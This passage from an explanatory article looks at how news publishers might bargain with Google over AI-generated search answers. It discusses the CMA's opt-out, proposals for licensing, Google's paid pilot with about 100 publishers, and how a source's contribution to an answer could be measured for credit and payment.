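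The table assumes that other pages are good enough to replace the missing ones, which is true for a film's release date. But for an exclusive interview or a long investigation, Google may have no other source on the first day, and a single publisher can then keep the answer off the page. That advantage may not last, because competitors can lawfully report the facts in their own words and let Google use their versions. Brian Warner's refusal to supply CelebrityNetWorth's data failed partly because Google found some of his numbers on sites that had cited him.

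If many good sources opted out, the AI answers might also get worse, giving Google a reason to win those sources back. The CMA relies partly on this effect. It is most likely in subjects with few expert publishers, such as specialist medicine or local news, and least likely where hundreds of sites cover the same topics.

Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London have argued in a competition law journal that an opt-out would be ineffective, according to Search Engine Journal. Davies worked at Google as a software engineer until 2022. They told the CMA that it should require licensing instead, because the EU's press publishers' right had let publishers refuse but had not given them enough bargaining power to get paid.

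They are probably right about most publishers acting alone. But a publisher with a strong brand and many subscribers may not need Google's AI links, and it can now opt out of them while keeping its ordinary extracts, which publishers couldn't do in Germany in 2014. The right to refuse also gives a publisher with exclusive material something to sell. If a site publishes what many others do, Google would lose almost nothing by its leaving, so a threat to leave is unlikely to produce an offer.

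David Buttle, founder of SPUR, a publishers' coalition on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send just enough visitors to keep publishers participating voluntarily, so that it never has to offer them anything else. Abu-Fadel reports that Google has made links more prominent in its AI features and added rows of recent articles, which Google describes as ways to help people find websites. Both accounts may be true, and publishers do benefit from the extra visits. But under Buttle's account, Google decides how much to offer, and publishers can only accept it or leave.

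### Google's payment pilot

Google has started a pilot with roughly 100 publishers in which it pays them when their content contributes significantly to an AI answer. This is closer to what Penske and others have asked for than a flat fee for training, because payment depends on use. The pilot also weakens any claim that paying for grounding is impossible in practice.

Deciding what counts as a significant contribution is difficult, as Google argued in the UK. The CMA had proposed that Google credit sources that made a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that these sources were inherently difficult to identify and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and technically challenging, and removed it. Payment is a separate question from credit, but it also depends on tracing an answer back to its sources.

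How Google measures each site's contribution to an answer could decide who gets paid. If five local sites report the same council vote and Google bases an answer on all five, it could test each site's contribution by removing its page and seeing whether the answer changes. It wouldn't, because the other four contain the same fact. By this test none of the five contributed anything, although there would be no answer if Google removed them all. Google could instead give each site a fifth of the credit. That seems fairer to the five sites, but it would also reward a sixth that had copied the story from one of the others.

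A publisher with an exclusive does well under both methods until others rewrite the story. Its share then falls to zero or a fraction, even though it paid for all of the reporting. To reward the original source, Google would have to work out who published first and who followed. Dates and links would often reveal this, but not always.

Any payment would also have to be large enough to matter. At the advertising rates Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used ($9 to $31 per thousand page views), a site that loses 40,000 single-page visits a month loses about $360 to $1,240 in advertising revenue. A payment of that size would cover that loss but not the loss of readers who might have subscribed.

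In a voluntary pilot, Google can choose the participants and end the programme if it costs too much. Publishers outside the pilot can only opt out of AI answers. In France, by contrast, Google had to negotiate with any publisher that asked, and could not cut that publisher's extracts during the talks. The opt-out offers similar protection against retaliation, because Google may not punish a site for using it. Neither the US courts nor the CMA has yet required Google to negotiate with publishers over AI answers.

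The CMA plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers to see whether the opt-out has improved publishers' bargaining position. The pilot will be useful evidence if it keeps growing and publishers that threaten to leave get better offers than those that don't. If Google pays only sites it can't easily replace, the rest will still need a regulator or legislature to help them get paid.
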